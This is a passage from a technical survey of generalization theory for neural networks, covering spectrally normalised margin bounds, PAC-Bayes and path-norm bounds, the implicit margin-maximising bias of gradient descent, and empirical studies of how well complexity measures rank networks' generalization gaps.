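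With one layer and one output, the weight matrix is the single row w, so s₁ and b₁ both equal ‖w‖. The bracket is then 1 and S is ‖w‖. The main term becomes r‖w‖/(γ√N) = r/(Δ√N), which matches the Rademacher bound for hyperplanes up to constants and logarithms.

Width and depth appear explicitly only in the logarithms, but they also affect S. Each ratio b_i/s_i lies between 1 and the number of neurons in the layer, and the bracket sums one term for each of the L layers. If all the ratios equal 10, the bracket contributes a factor of 10 × L^(3/2).

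### Covering a network layer by layer

The proof replaces an infinite class of networks with a finite list. A list covers the class to within ε if, for every allowed network, some entry's outputs on all N training inputs differ from the network's by a vector of length at most ε.

1. Cover one layer. We can write its weight matrix as a weighted average of at most 2H² simple matrices, each with a single non-zero weight. Drawing k of these at random and averaging them gives an approximation whose error shrinks as 1/√k. An accuracy of ε₁ needs k of about Nr²b₁²/ε₁², so a list of (2H²)^k averages is long enough.
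2. Move to the next layer. For every entry on the first list, make a new list for the second layer, using that entry's outputs as the inputs. The second layer can magnify the error left from the first by at most s₂.
3. Repeat up to the output. The lengths of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing the allowed error among the layers in the best way produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2 in S.
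4. Convert the list into a limit on the Rademacher complexity by combining lists of every accuracy. The ramp loss then gives the error bound, as it did for hyperplanes.
5. Apply a union bound over a grid of values for γ, the s_i and the b_i, because nobody knows them before training.

Step 2 fixes the gap in the earlier argument. The list includes the features from every allowed setting of the hidden weights, so the learned features may depend on the labels.

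Any bound that holds for this whole class must include the product of spectral norms. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r grows at least in proportion to r, because these networks include the linear classifiers with weight norm up to r. Their lower bound does not contain the bracket, so a better proof might shrink that part.

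### Margins under true and random labels

To test the measure, Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with all normalization and regularization removed, once with true labels and once with random ones. The raw output margins had similar distributions, but after each margin was divided by rS/√N, the random-label margins were clearly smaller. Unlike the VC dimension, the normalized margin therefore distinguishes a network that learned from true labels from one that memorized random ones.

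The same ordering held across data sets. Normalised margins were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and random labels pushed the MNIST margins slightly below those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The CIFAR-100 result was less convincing, because its margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. These margins match its high test error only roughly, since a network trained on CIFAR-100 still does much better than chance.

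The weights kept growing throughout training, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised, as did the gap between training and test error. Weight decay barely changed the margins. These are comparisons of distributions within one architecture, and they don't require the bound itself to be numerically useful.

Predictions were also less robust to random noise for images with small margins. Adding noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins changed the predicted label in 5.86% of cases, compared with 0.04% for images with large margins.

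### How modest layers add up to a vacuous bound

Suppose a network has 60,000 training inputs of length 1, and every training example has an output margin of 1. Let every ratio b_i/s_i be 10, which is low for layers with a hundred neurons. The main term, rS/(γ√N), is then as follows, with all constants and logarithms left out:

| Layers | Spectral norm 1 per layer | 1.5 per layer | 2 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
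| 3 | 21% | 72% | 170% |
| 5 | 46% | 347% | 1,461% |
| 10 | 129% | 7,445% | 132,200% |

A layer that at most doubles the length of its input is not extreme, but the factors for ten such layers multiply to 1,024. The first column is close to the best possible case, since layers that don't lengthen their inputs can't produce an output margin above about 1.4 from inputs of length 1.

The omitted factors make the bound much larger. For norms fixed in advance, Bartlett and colleagues give a factor of 72 ln(2H) ln N, which is about 5,800 for inputs with 784 pixels. Even for a single hyperplane with R/Δ = 10, the main term is then about 23,800%, compared with 8.2% in the Rademacher bound.

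The product of the layers' spectral norms describes the worst case, in which each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Real inputs rarely line up like this, and ReLU sets many values to zero. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether an average over real data could replace the worst case. If training raises the output margins as fast as it raises the product, the bound does not grow. But measurements by Nagarajan and Kolter show that such bounds can grow even as the training set size N increases.

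### Other ways to measure the weights

Neyshabur and others derived a similar bound from PAC-Bayes theory. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, give it in a form whose main term is

√[ R²L²H ln(LH) (s₁…s_L)² (f₁²/s₁² + … + f_L²/s_L²) / (γ²N) ]

where f_i is the Frobenius norm of layer i, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

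The proof adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight. Stronger noise gives a smaller PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy network, because the divergence between the noisy network and a prior centred at zero is the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the noise variance. The noise can be increased as long as, with probability at least one half, it changes every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. The noisy network then still classifies examples with a margin of γ correctly, and the guarantee carries over to the original network. A wider margin therefore allows stronger noise. The product of spectral norms enters the bound because it limits how far a change in one layer's weights can move the output.

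According to Bartlett and colleagues, this bound never improves on theirs, apart from logarithmic factors. Yi and colleagues tighten the PAC-Bayes approach by using more noise in directions where the output is less sensitive. They compare their bound with earlier ones only as formulas, so the comparison doesn't establish that any of these bounds falls below 100% for a practical network.

Another line of work removes the explicit dependence on size. A 2015 bound by Neyshabur and others uses the product of Frobenius norms but includes a factor that doubles with every layer. Golowich and others reduced this factor to about √L in 2018, a better dependence on depth that Rana, Das and colleagues (2026) credit to them in *Learning in the Right Directions*. The formula doesn't include the width, but width still affects the bound through the norms. A layer of 100 neurons with mutually perpendicular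 weight vectors of length 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. For a network with four such layers and a similar output layer of ten neurons, the product of the Frobenius norms is about 31,600, while the spectral complexity S is about 870.

For networks with one hidden layer, the path norm avoids some of this waste. If hidden neuron j has incoming weights w_j and output weight v_j, the path norm is the sum of |v_j|‖w_j‖ over the hidden neurons. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its output weight changes neither the function nor the path norm. We can therefore treat the network as a linear combination of neurons with unit-length incoming weights, and the path norm replaces ‖w‖ in the Rademacher bound, with an extra constant factor.

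The path norm still includes the weights' initial values, which reflect no learning. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons, incoming weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of ±0.01 has a path norm of 100 before training starts. With N = 13,007 and inputs of length 1, the resulting bound on the generalization gap is about 350%. If training then moves each incoming weight vector by 0.01 without changing the output weights, the path norm computed from those movements and the output weights is only 1.

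Lei and Xie (2026) use this difference in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. Their bound has two main parts. The first is the complexity of a linear classifier on the frozen features that the hidden layer computed before training. The second is the path norm of the movement, which is the sum over neurons of |v_j| times the distance that w_j moved. The second part depends directly on the number of neurons only through a logarithm. Earlier bounds based on the distance from initialization used Frobenius or similar norms, and several also grew with the square root of the width.

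They tested the bound on two-class problems, distinguishing 1s from 7s in MNIST and airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had up to 262,144 hidden neurons and about 270 million parameters, and were trained on 13,007 images. With all constants included, this was the only bound they compared that stayed below 1 at every width on both data sets. This is an advance for such wide networks, but a bound below 1 can still be uninformative, because guessing between two balanced classes already gives an error of 50%. The result also covers only networks with a single hidden layer that were trained briefly.

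### Why training widens the margin

Bartlett and colleagues left open why ordinary training should return networks with large margins at all. For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found an answer. They minimize the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, on data that some hyperplane through the origin separates, with no penalty on the weights and no mention of a margin. From any starting point, and with a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

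w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example. That is the hard-margin support vector machine. The remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets and always grows much more slowly than ln t, so the direction of w(t) tends to the direction of the widest margin.

The loss on a correctly classified example never reaches zero, so the weights grow without limit. An example's influence on the weight updates is about exp(−y(w·x)), which shrinks exponentially as y(w·x) grows. Eventually only the examples closest to the hyperplane matter, and w becomes a sum of those examples with positive coefficients, which is the condition that defines the support vector machine's solution.

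The three points used earlier, a negative one at (−1, 0) and positive ones at (1, 0) and (5, 4), show this. The margin is widest when w points in the direction (1, 0). When w starts at zero, the first step moves it in the direction (7, 4), because the far point contributes most to the gradient. Within a few steps, the far point's score is so high that it contributes almost nothing. With a step size of 0.1, the second weight settles at about 0.27 while the first keeps growing like ln t, so the direction of w approaches (1, 0).

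The weight direction converges very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the difference between the current direction and its limit falls like 1/ln t, so halving that difference requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly increasing the norm while the direction slowly rotates.

This explains a pattern that looks like overfitting. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization:

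| Passes through the data | Training error | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. In the linear theory, larger weights make the classifier more confident in all its predictions, including its wrong predictions on new examples, so the loss on those examples rises even as the boundary improves. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training.

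The result depends on the loss and the training method. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent reaches the widest margin for a large family of losses with fast-falling tails, even in linear networks of any depth, but not for losses with heavier tails. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, momentum did not change the limit. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and is often used for large models, reached zero training error but converged to a different hyperplane.

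### Networks whose outputs scale with their weights

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous. The paper defines the normalised margin as the smallest output margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights.

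Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, this smoothed margin is ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, which differs from the true normalised margin by at most ln N/‖θ‖^L, so the difference vanishes as the weights grow. The proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens θ and a part that changes its direction, and shows that any change in direction raises the smoothed margin.

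The theorem has several conditions:

- The network has no bias terms.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do.
- The network has already fitted the training data.
- For ReLU networks, training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The version for ordinary gradient descent needs smoother activation functions.

In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiments with ordinary step sizes, the normalised margin kept growing after the network had fitted the training data, but it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The margin also grew in networks with bias terms, which the theorem doesn't cover.

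An increasing margin need not reach the maximum. Lyu and Li prove only that the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT) conditions for maximising the normalised margin. These conditions guarantee the maximum for a hyperplane, but a network can satisfy them without reaching it, just as a function can have zero slope away from its peak.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, examined when the limit is a true maximum. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, it always is. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it may not even be a local maximum. They constructed a data set on which gradient flow from random starting weights ends up at such a point with positive probability. In their illustration, one hidden neuron's weights grow without bound while another's stop changing,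 so the second neuron's share of the weights shrinks to zero. If every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input from every training example, and no weights are shared, the limit is at least a local maximum. In convolutional networks, which share weights, non-zero inputs do not guarantee a local maximum.

### What a wide margin implies about test error

For linear classifiers, the argument in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) seems complete. Gradient descent converges to the classifier with the widest margin, and margin bounds guarantee low error for classifiers with wide margins, so the trained classifier generalizes.

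Gradient descent can only find the widest margin that the data allow. With random labels and more dimensions than examples, it still converges to the widest margin, but that margin is narrow and the bound is rightly vacuous. Gradient descent's bias toward wide margins therefore explains good test error only if the true labels allow a wide margin, which depends on the data.

A classifier can have very low error even when its margin bound is vacuous, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Hanneke and Kontorovich also proved a guarantee for a perceptron that isn't designed to maximize the margin, and it is of the same order as the guarantee for the maximum-margin classifier.

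Stronger assumptions about the data can give better bounds. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) studies inputs drawn from clusters whose noise has light tails, as Gaussian noise does, in far more dimensions than there are examples. It bounds the error of the widest-margin classifier directly, and Soudry and colleagues' theorem extends the bound to logistic regression trained by gradient descent.

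For deep networks, the link between training and the bounds is partial. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most (‖θ‖/√L)^L, so a large value of Lyu and Li's normalised margin limits the complexity term in bounds that use this product. However, nobody has shown that the margins reached in practice are large enough to make those bounds useful, and the table of layer norms suggests how far off they can be. The theorems also describe very long training after the network has fitted the data, whereas most training runs stop much earlier.

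The choice of optimizer matters too, as the Adam example shows, and Rana and colleagues build it into the complexity measure. They hold the weights fixed and consider all the updates an optimizer could make from the next batch of examples. Their measure is the Rademacher complexity of the gradient noise along those updates. From it they derive a guaranteed decrease in the true loss for a single step, under assumptions about how sharply the loss curves. They used estimates of the measure to choose between Adam and plain gradient steps while fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, and after 100 updates the loss was lower than with either method alone. The guarantee covers only the progress of one update, so it does not bound the test error of the finished network.

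## Do margin-based measures track test error?

Most bounds on the test error of whole networks are far above 100%, but they might still help us compare networks. If a bound is 5,000% for one network and 9,000% for another, and the first network does better on new data, the bound has ranked them correctly.

A generalization bound must lie above the true error with high probability. For a complexity measure, it is enough that networks with lower values tend to have smaller generalization gaps. A quantity can have either property without the other. Dividing a valid bound by a thousand destroys the guarantee but leaves the ranking unchanged. The VC bound is always valid, but it ranks small networks ahead of larger ones, which often do better. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that "complexity" refers to a whole class of classifiers in learning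 theory, but to measurements of one trained network in these experiments.

### Scoring a ranking

The usual score for a ranking is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger generalization gap, and −1 if it doesn't. τ is the average over all pairs. If three networks have gaps of 10, 12 and 15 percentage points and the measure's values are 3, 5 and 4, two of the three pairs are in the right order, so τ is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A perfect ranking has τ = 1, a reversed one has τ = −1, and guessing gives about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

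A measure can get a high τ by tracking a single setting, such as network depth. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur et al., 2019) considers a measure that reflects only depth and is otherwise random. It would have τ = 0.36 on the paper's networks, because the deeper ones generalized better. The paper therefore also computes τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one training setting, such as the learning rate. It averages the results for each setting, then averages across settings. On the resulting score, Ψ, the depth-only measure gets 0.11.

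### Margins at several layers

Margins did best in an earlier study. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measured them inside the network instead of only at its output. Each layer turns an input into a vector v, which the remaining layers then classify. For each training image, they estimated how far v would have to move to reach the boundary between the correct class and its strongest rival:

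distance ≈ (score of the correct class − score of the rival) / (length of the gradient of that difference with respect to v)

For a hyperplane this is the exact distance. For a network it is an approximation, because it treats the scores as linear in v.

They then divided the distance by the root-mean-square distance of the layer's vectors from their average. Without this step, scaling one layer up and the next one down could widen the margins. The root-mean-square distance is at most the radius R, so the normalised margin is similar to Δ/R, but each image has its own value.

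Five numbers summarised the margins at each layer: the median, the two quartiles and two values near the ends of the distribution. With the input and three hidden layers, that makes 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on their logarithms predicted the generalization gap. The table gives R² on networks that were not used to fit the regression, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average gap.

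| Used for the prediction | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 residual networks, CIFAR-10 | 324 residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| All 20, margins not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Spectrally normalised output margins | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

The last row uses the margins from the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to that bound, which is meant to stay above the test error, not to predict it.

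The numbers are impressive, but the regression has 21 coefficients, fitted to about 194 networks of the same family as the test networks. The result shows that the margins contain a lot of information about the gap, but it doesn't give a formula that we could apply to a new architecture. The gaps were also unusually easy to tell apart, because some of the convolutional networks were trained on data with 20% random labels, and others had such strong weight decay that they fitted the training data badly. The 2019 study lists similar objections and adds that none of these comparisons varied the depth.

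A smaller study, *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), trained 100 convolutional networks from starting weights of different sizes. Networks with lower test error had larger normalised margins overall, and the area under the curve of sorted margins predicted their relative performance. But only the size of the starting weights varied, so it may have caused the differences in both margin and test error.

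### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations in their 2019 study. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width), which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeat runs and a second data set, photographs of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because with a fixed number of training steps some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap.

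They computed more than 40 measures. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, where a positive number means that larger values go with larger gaps, as they should:

| Measure | All pairs (τ) | One setting at a time (Ψ) | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Spectral margin bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
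| Inverse of the output margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The VC bound depends only on the architecture, so it doesn't change with the other five settings. It increases with depth and width, but the larger networks had smaller generalization gaps.

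The spectral bound did worse, although it uses the trained weights and the margins. It ranked about 23% of all pairs correctly, and its correlation was negative for each of the seven settings. This is partly because it multiplies the layers' norms. When only depth varied, a measure based on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms had a correlation of −0.91 with the gap, while a version based on their sum had +0.91. Dropout also raised most of the norms, even though it usually reduces the gap.

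The output margin was only slightly better than guessing. This doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because the measure here is much cruder. It is the tenth percentile of the raw output margins, with no normalisation, hidden layers or fitted coefficients. The stopping rule also puts it at a disadvantage, because networks with the same training loss tend to have similar output margins. The margin did about as well as the small leftover differences in the loss (a Ψ of 0.15). When only dropout varied, the inverse margin's correlation was −0.59, so the networks with smaller gaps tended to have smaller margins. (One appendix table prints the inverse margin's correlations with all the signs reversed, probably because it lists the margin itself.) Dividing other measures by the margin changed little. For example, the Ψ of the product of spectral norms moved from −0.48 to −0.46.

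Sharpness, which measures how easily a change in the weights damages the fit, did best. It is based on the largest change that keeps the training error within 10%. The best version scales the change to the size of each weight, and its Ψ was higher than that of the true gap with 2 points of noise added. Jiang and colleagues warn that they used fairly small convolutional networks, two image data sets and no data augmentation.

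### Averages and worst cases

Ψ is still an average, so a measure can score well on it while getting one kind of change completely wrong. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory of generalization should be scored on its worst case. They varied width, depth, learning rate and the number of training examples on CIFAR-10 and Street View House Numbers, and compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments.

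By this standard, no measure did better than chance, because each one always predicted the wrong direction for some change of settings. A single bad case among many is enough to fail this test, so the breakdown by setting is more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, which is the easiest case because most of the formulas divide by √N. None reliably predicted the effect of width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were right in a large share of cases. Norm-based measures best predicted the effect of the learning rate.

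The support vector machine illustrates why no single measure should be expected to work everywhere. The VC dimension is enough to explain its success when there are far more examples than dimensions. It can't explain why the classifier does equally well as we keep adding dimensions, but the margin may. A bound can also use the length of the learned weight vector w, but that length depends on the data and the training method, so it predicts test error only while the two continue to interact in the same way.

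The opposite extreme is to measure the error on held-out images. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this gives a sharp estimate for one network but does not explain why that network generalizes.

### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest in which entrants could not fit coefficients to a large pool of networks. They submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, ideally larger for networks with larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Entrants could try the program on two public groups of networks, and a leaderboard scored it on two more. Four hidden groups decided the final ranking. The networks in the hidden groups had been trained to classify flowers, pets, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, so a program tuned to one data set was likely to do badly. The program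 had no direct access to the optimizer or other training choices. Networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy could differ by as much as 20 points in test accuracy.

The score was conditional mutual information, which is how much a complexity measure's ordering of two networks reveals about the ordering of their generalization gaps, given some of the training settings. Conditioning on those settings means a measure gets no credit for merely detecting one of them, such as depth. The score also ignores direction, so a measure that always ranks pairs backwards scores as well as one that is always right. In the 2019 study, the spectral bound scored quite well because it ranked pairs backwards so consistently.

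*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) describes a competition entry that scored high on both the development and the final tasks. The entry rates the quality of a trained network's internal representations, which is more like measuring margins at hidden layers than summing weight norms.

### Changing only the optimizer or the learning rate

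All these studies test whether a measure changes when the gap changes. Zhang and Louis tested whether measures stay constant when the test error does. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate. Test error barely changed, but the path norm did. A deep network's path norm is the square root of a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. Zhang and Louis also divide by √N.

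| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | around 0.1 | changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing by the margin did not help. In the first case it lowered the curve about tenfold and left its shape the same.

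The direction of the trend can also reverse with the learning rate. With 10,000 training images and gradient descent with momentum, replacing a growing share of the labels with wrong ones lowered the path norm at a learning rate of 0.001 but raised it at 0.1.

The measures also keep changing after the network has fitted its training data perfectly. With momentum, ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 passes through the data, with a path norm of around 500 that then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, it took about 114 passes. The path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after the fit. Test error stayed on a similar scale throughout. Zhang and Louis suggest that the network's outputs keep growing after the fit, much as the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit on separable data, and that Adam amplifies this growth.

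The margin alone was steadier. With both optimizers, the inverse margin fell quickly and then leveled off, at a slightly higher value with Adam. It varied less reliably with N. For ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, the inverse margin fell smoothly with increasing N when the learning rate was 0.001, but at 0.01 it stalled partway before falling again, with no corresponding change in accuracy.

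They also computed an instability score. For six combinations of data set and architecture, they trained networks with seven learning rates, two optimizers and two stopping rules, using eight random seeds for each configuration. They then took pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point and compared the values of each measure. The table converts their median scores into the factor by which the measure typically differs between two such networks:

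| Measure | Typical factor between equally good networks |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, scaled to the weights | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, unscaled | 1.7 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

Zhang and Louis use the parameter count as a stand-in for the VC dimension. It is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on training, but they say that stability doesn't make it a good measure. The score in the last row depends on how the measure is written and doesn't test how it ranks networks. If the spectral norms of two ResNet-50s differ by a factor of 4 in every layer, the products over 50 layers differ by 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. Taking the 50th root would reduce that factor to 4 without changing how the measure ranks networks of that depth.

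Another experiment avoids this problem, because the networks it compares compute the same function. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the trainable weights by a constant changes no output. Training these networks with an exponentially growing learning rate, and a matching schedule for weight decay, provably gives the same function at every step as training with a constant learning rate, but with ever larger weights. On MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed almost flat. A quantity that differs between identical classifiers can't be what determines their error. This defect can be repaired in some cases. Jiang and colleagues merged each batch normalisation step into the preceding layer before measuring anything, so the normalisation cancels the constant.

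The choice of optimizer affects which function a network learns, so a good measure should arguably respond to it. Zhang and Louis accept this only for changes that affect the predictions.

The PAC-Bayes bound they prefer, which is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, also tracked test error on scrambled MNIST images. When every image had its pixels rearranged in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network, the test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When the training and test images had unrelated rearrangements, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. For ResNet-50 with unrelated rearrangements, the path norm ranged from 0.016 to 3,375, depending on the optimizer and the stopping rule. But the PAC-Bayes bound is stable partly because, as described earlier, it ignores differences between training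 methods.

### Ranking networks on corrupted images

All the bounds assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested the measures when this assumption fails. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with corruptions or small perturbations. They computed every measure from the clean data and used it to predict the training accuracy minus the accuracy on the altered images.

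Each measure had to pick one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. The score, normalised regret, is 0 for picking the network with the smallest gap and 1 for picking the one with the largest:

| Choose the network with | Average regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Smallest gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
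| Lowest sharpness, unscaled | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Highest accuracy on clean held-out images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

Norm and margin measures gave mixed results, and none is among the best measures. The best measures did only slightly better than held-out accuracy, and the intervals overlap widely. The comparison includes only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a cutoff that Nakai and colleagues did not fix in advance. Some comparisons between groups of measures changed when they removed the cutoff.

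Measures that did well on average again failed in some cases. For one architecture on the corrupted images, many measures were at or below chance when the networks differed only in learning rate, but much more reliable when they differed only in weight decay. Measures that ranked networks well on clean images did not always do so on altered ones, and some that looked useless on clean images were informative on altered ones. Nakai and colleagues therefore recommend checking a measure on the relevant kind of data and for the setting one plans to vary. They did not test transformers, larger data sets or naturally occurring shifts.
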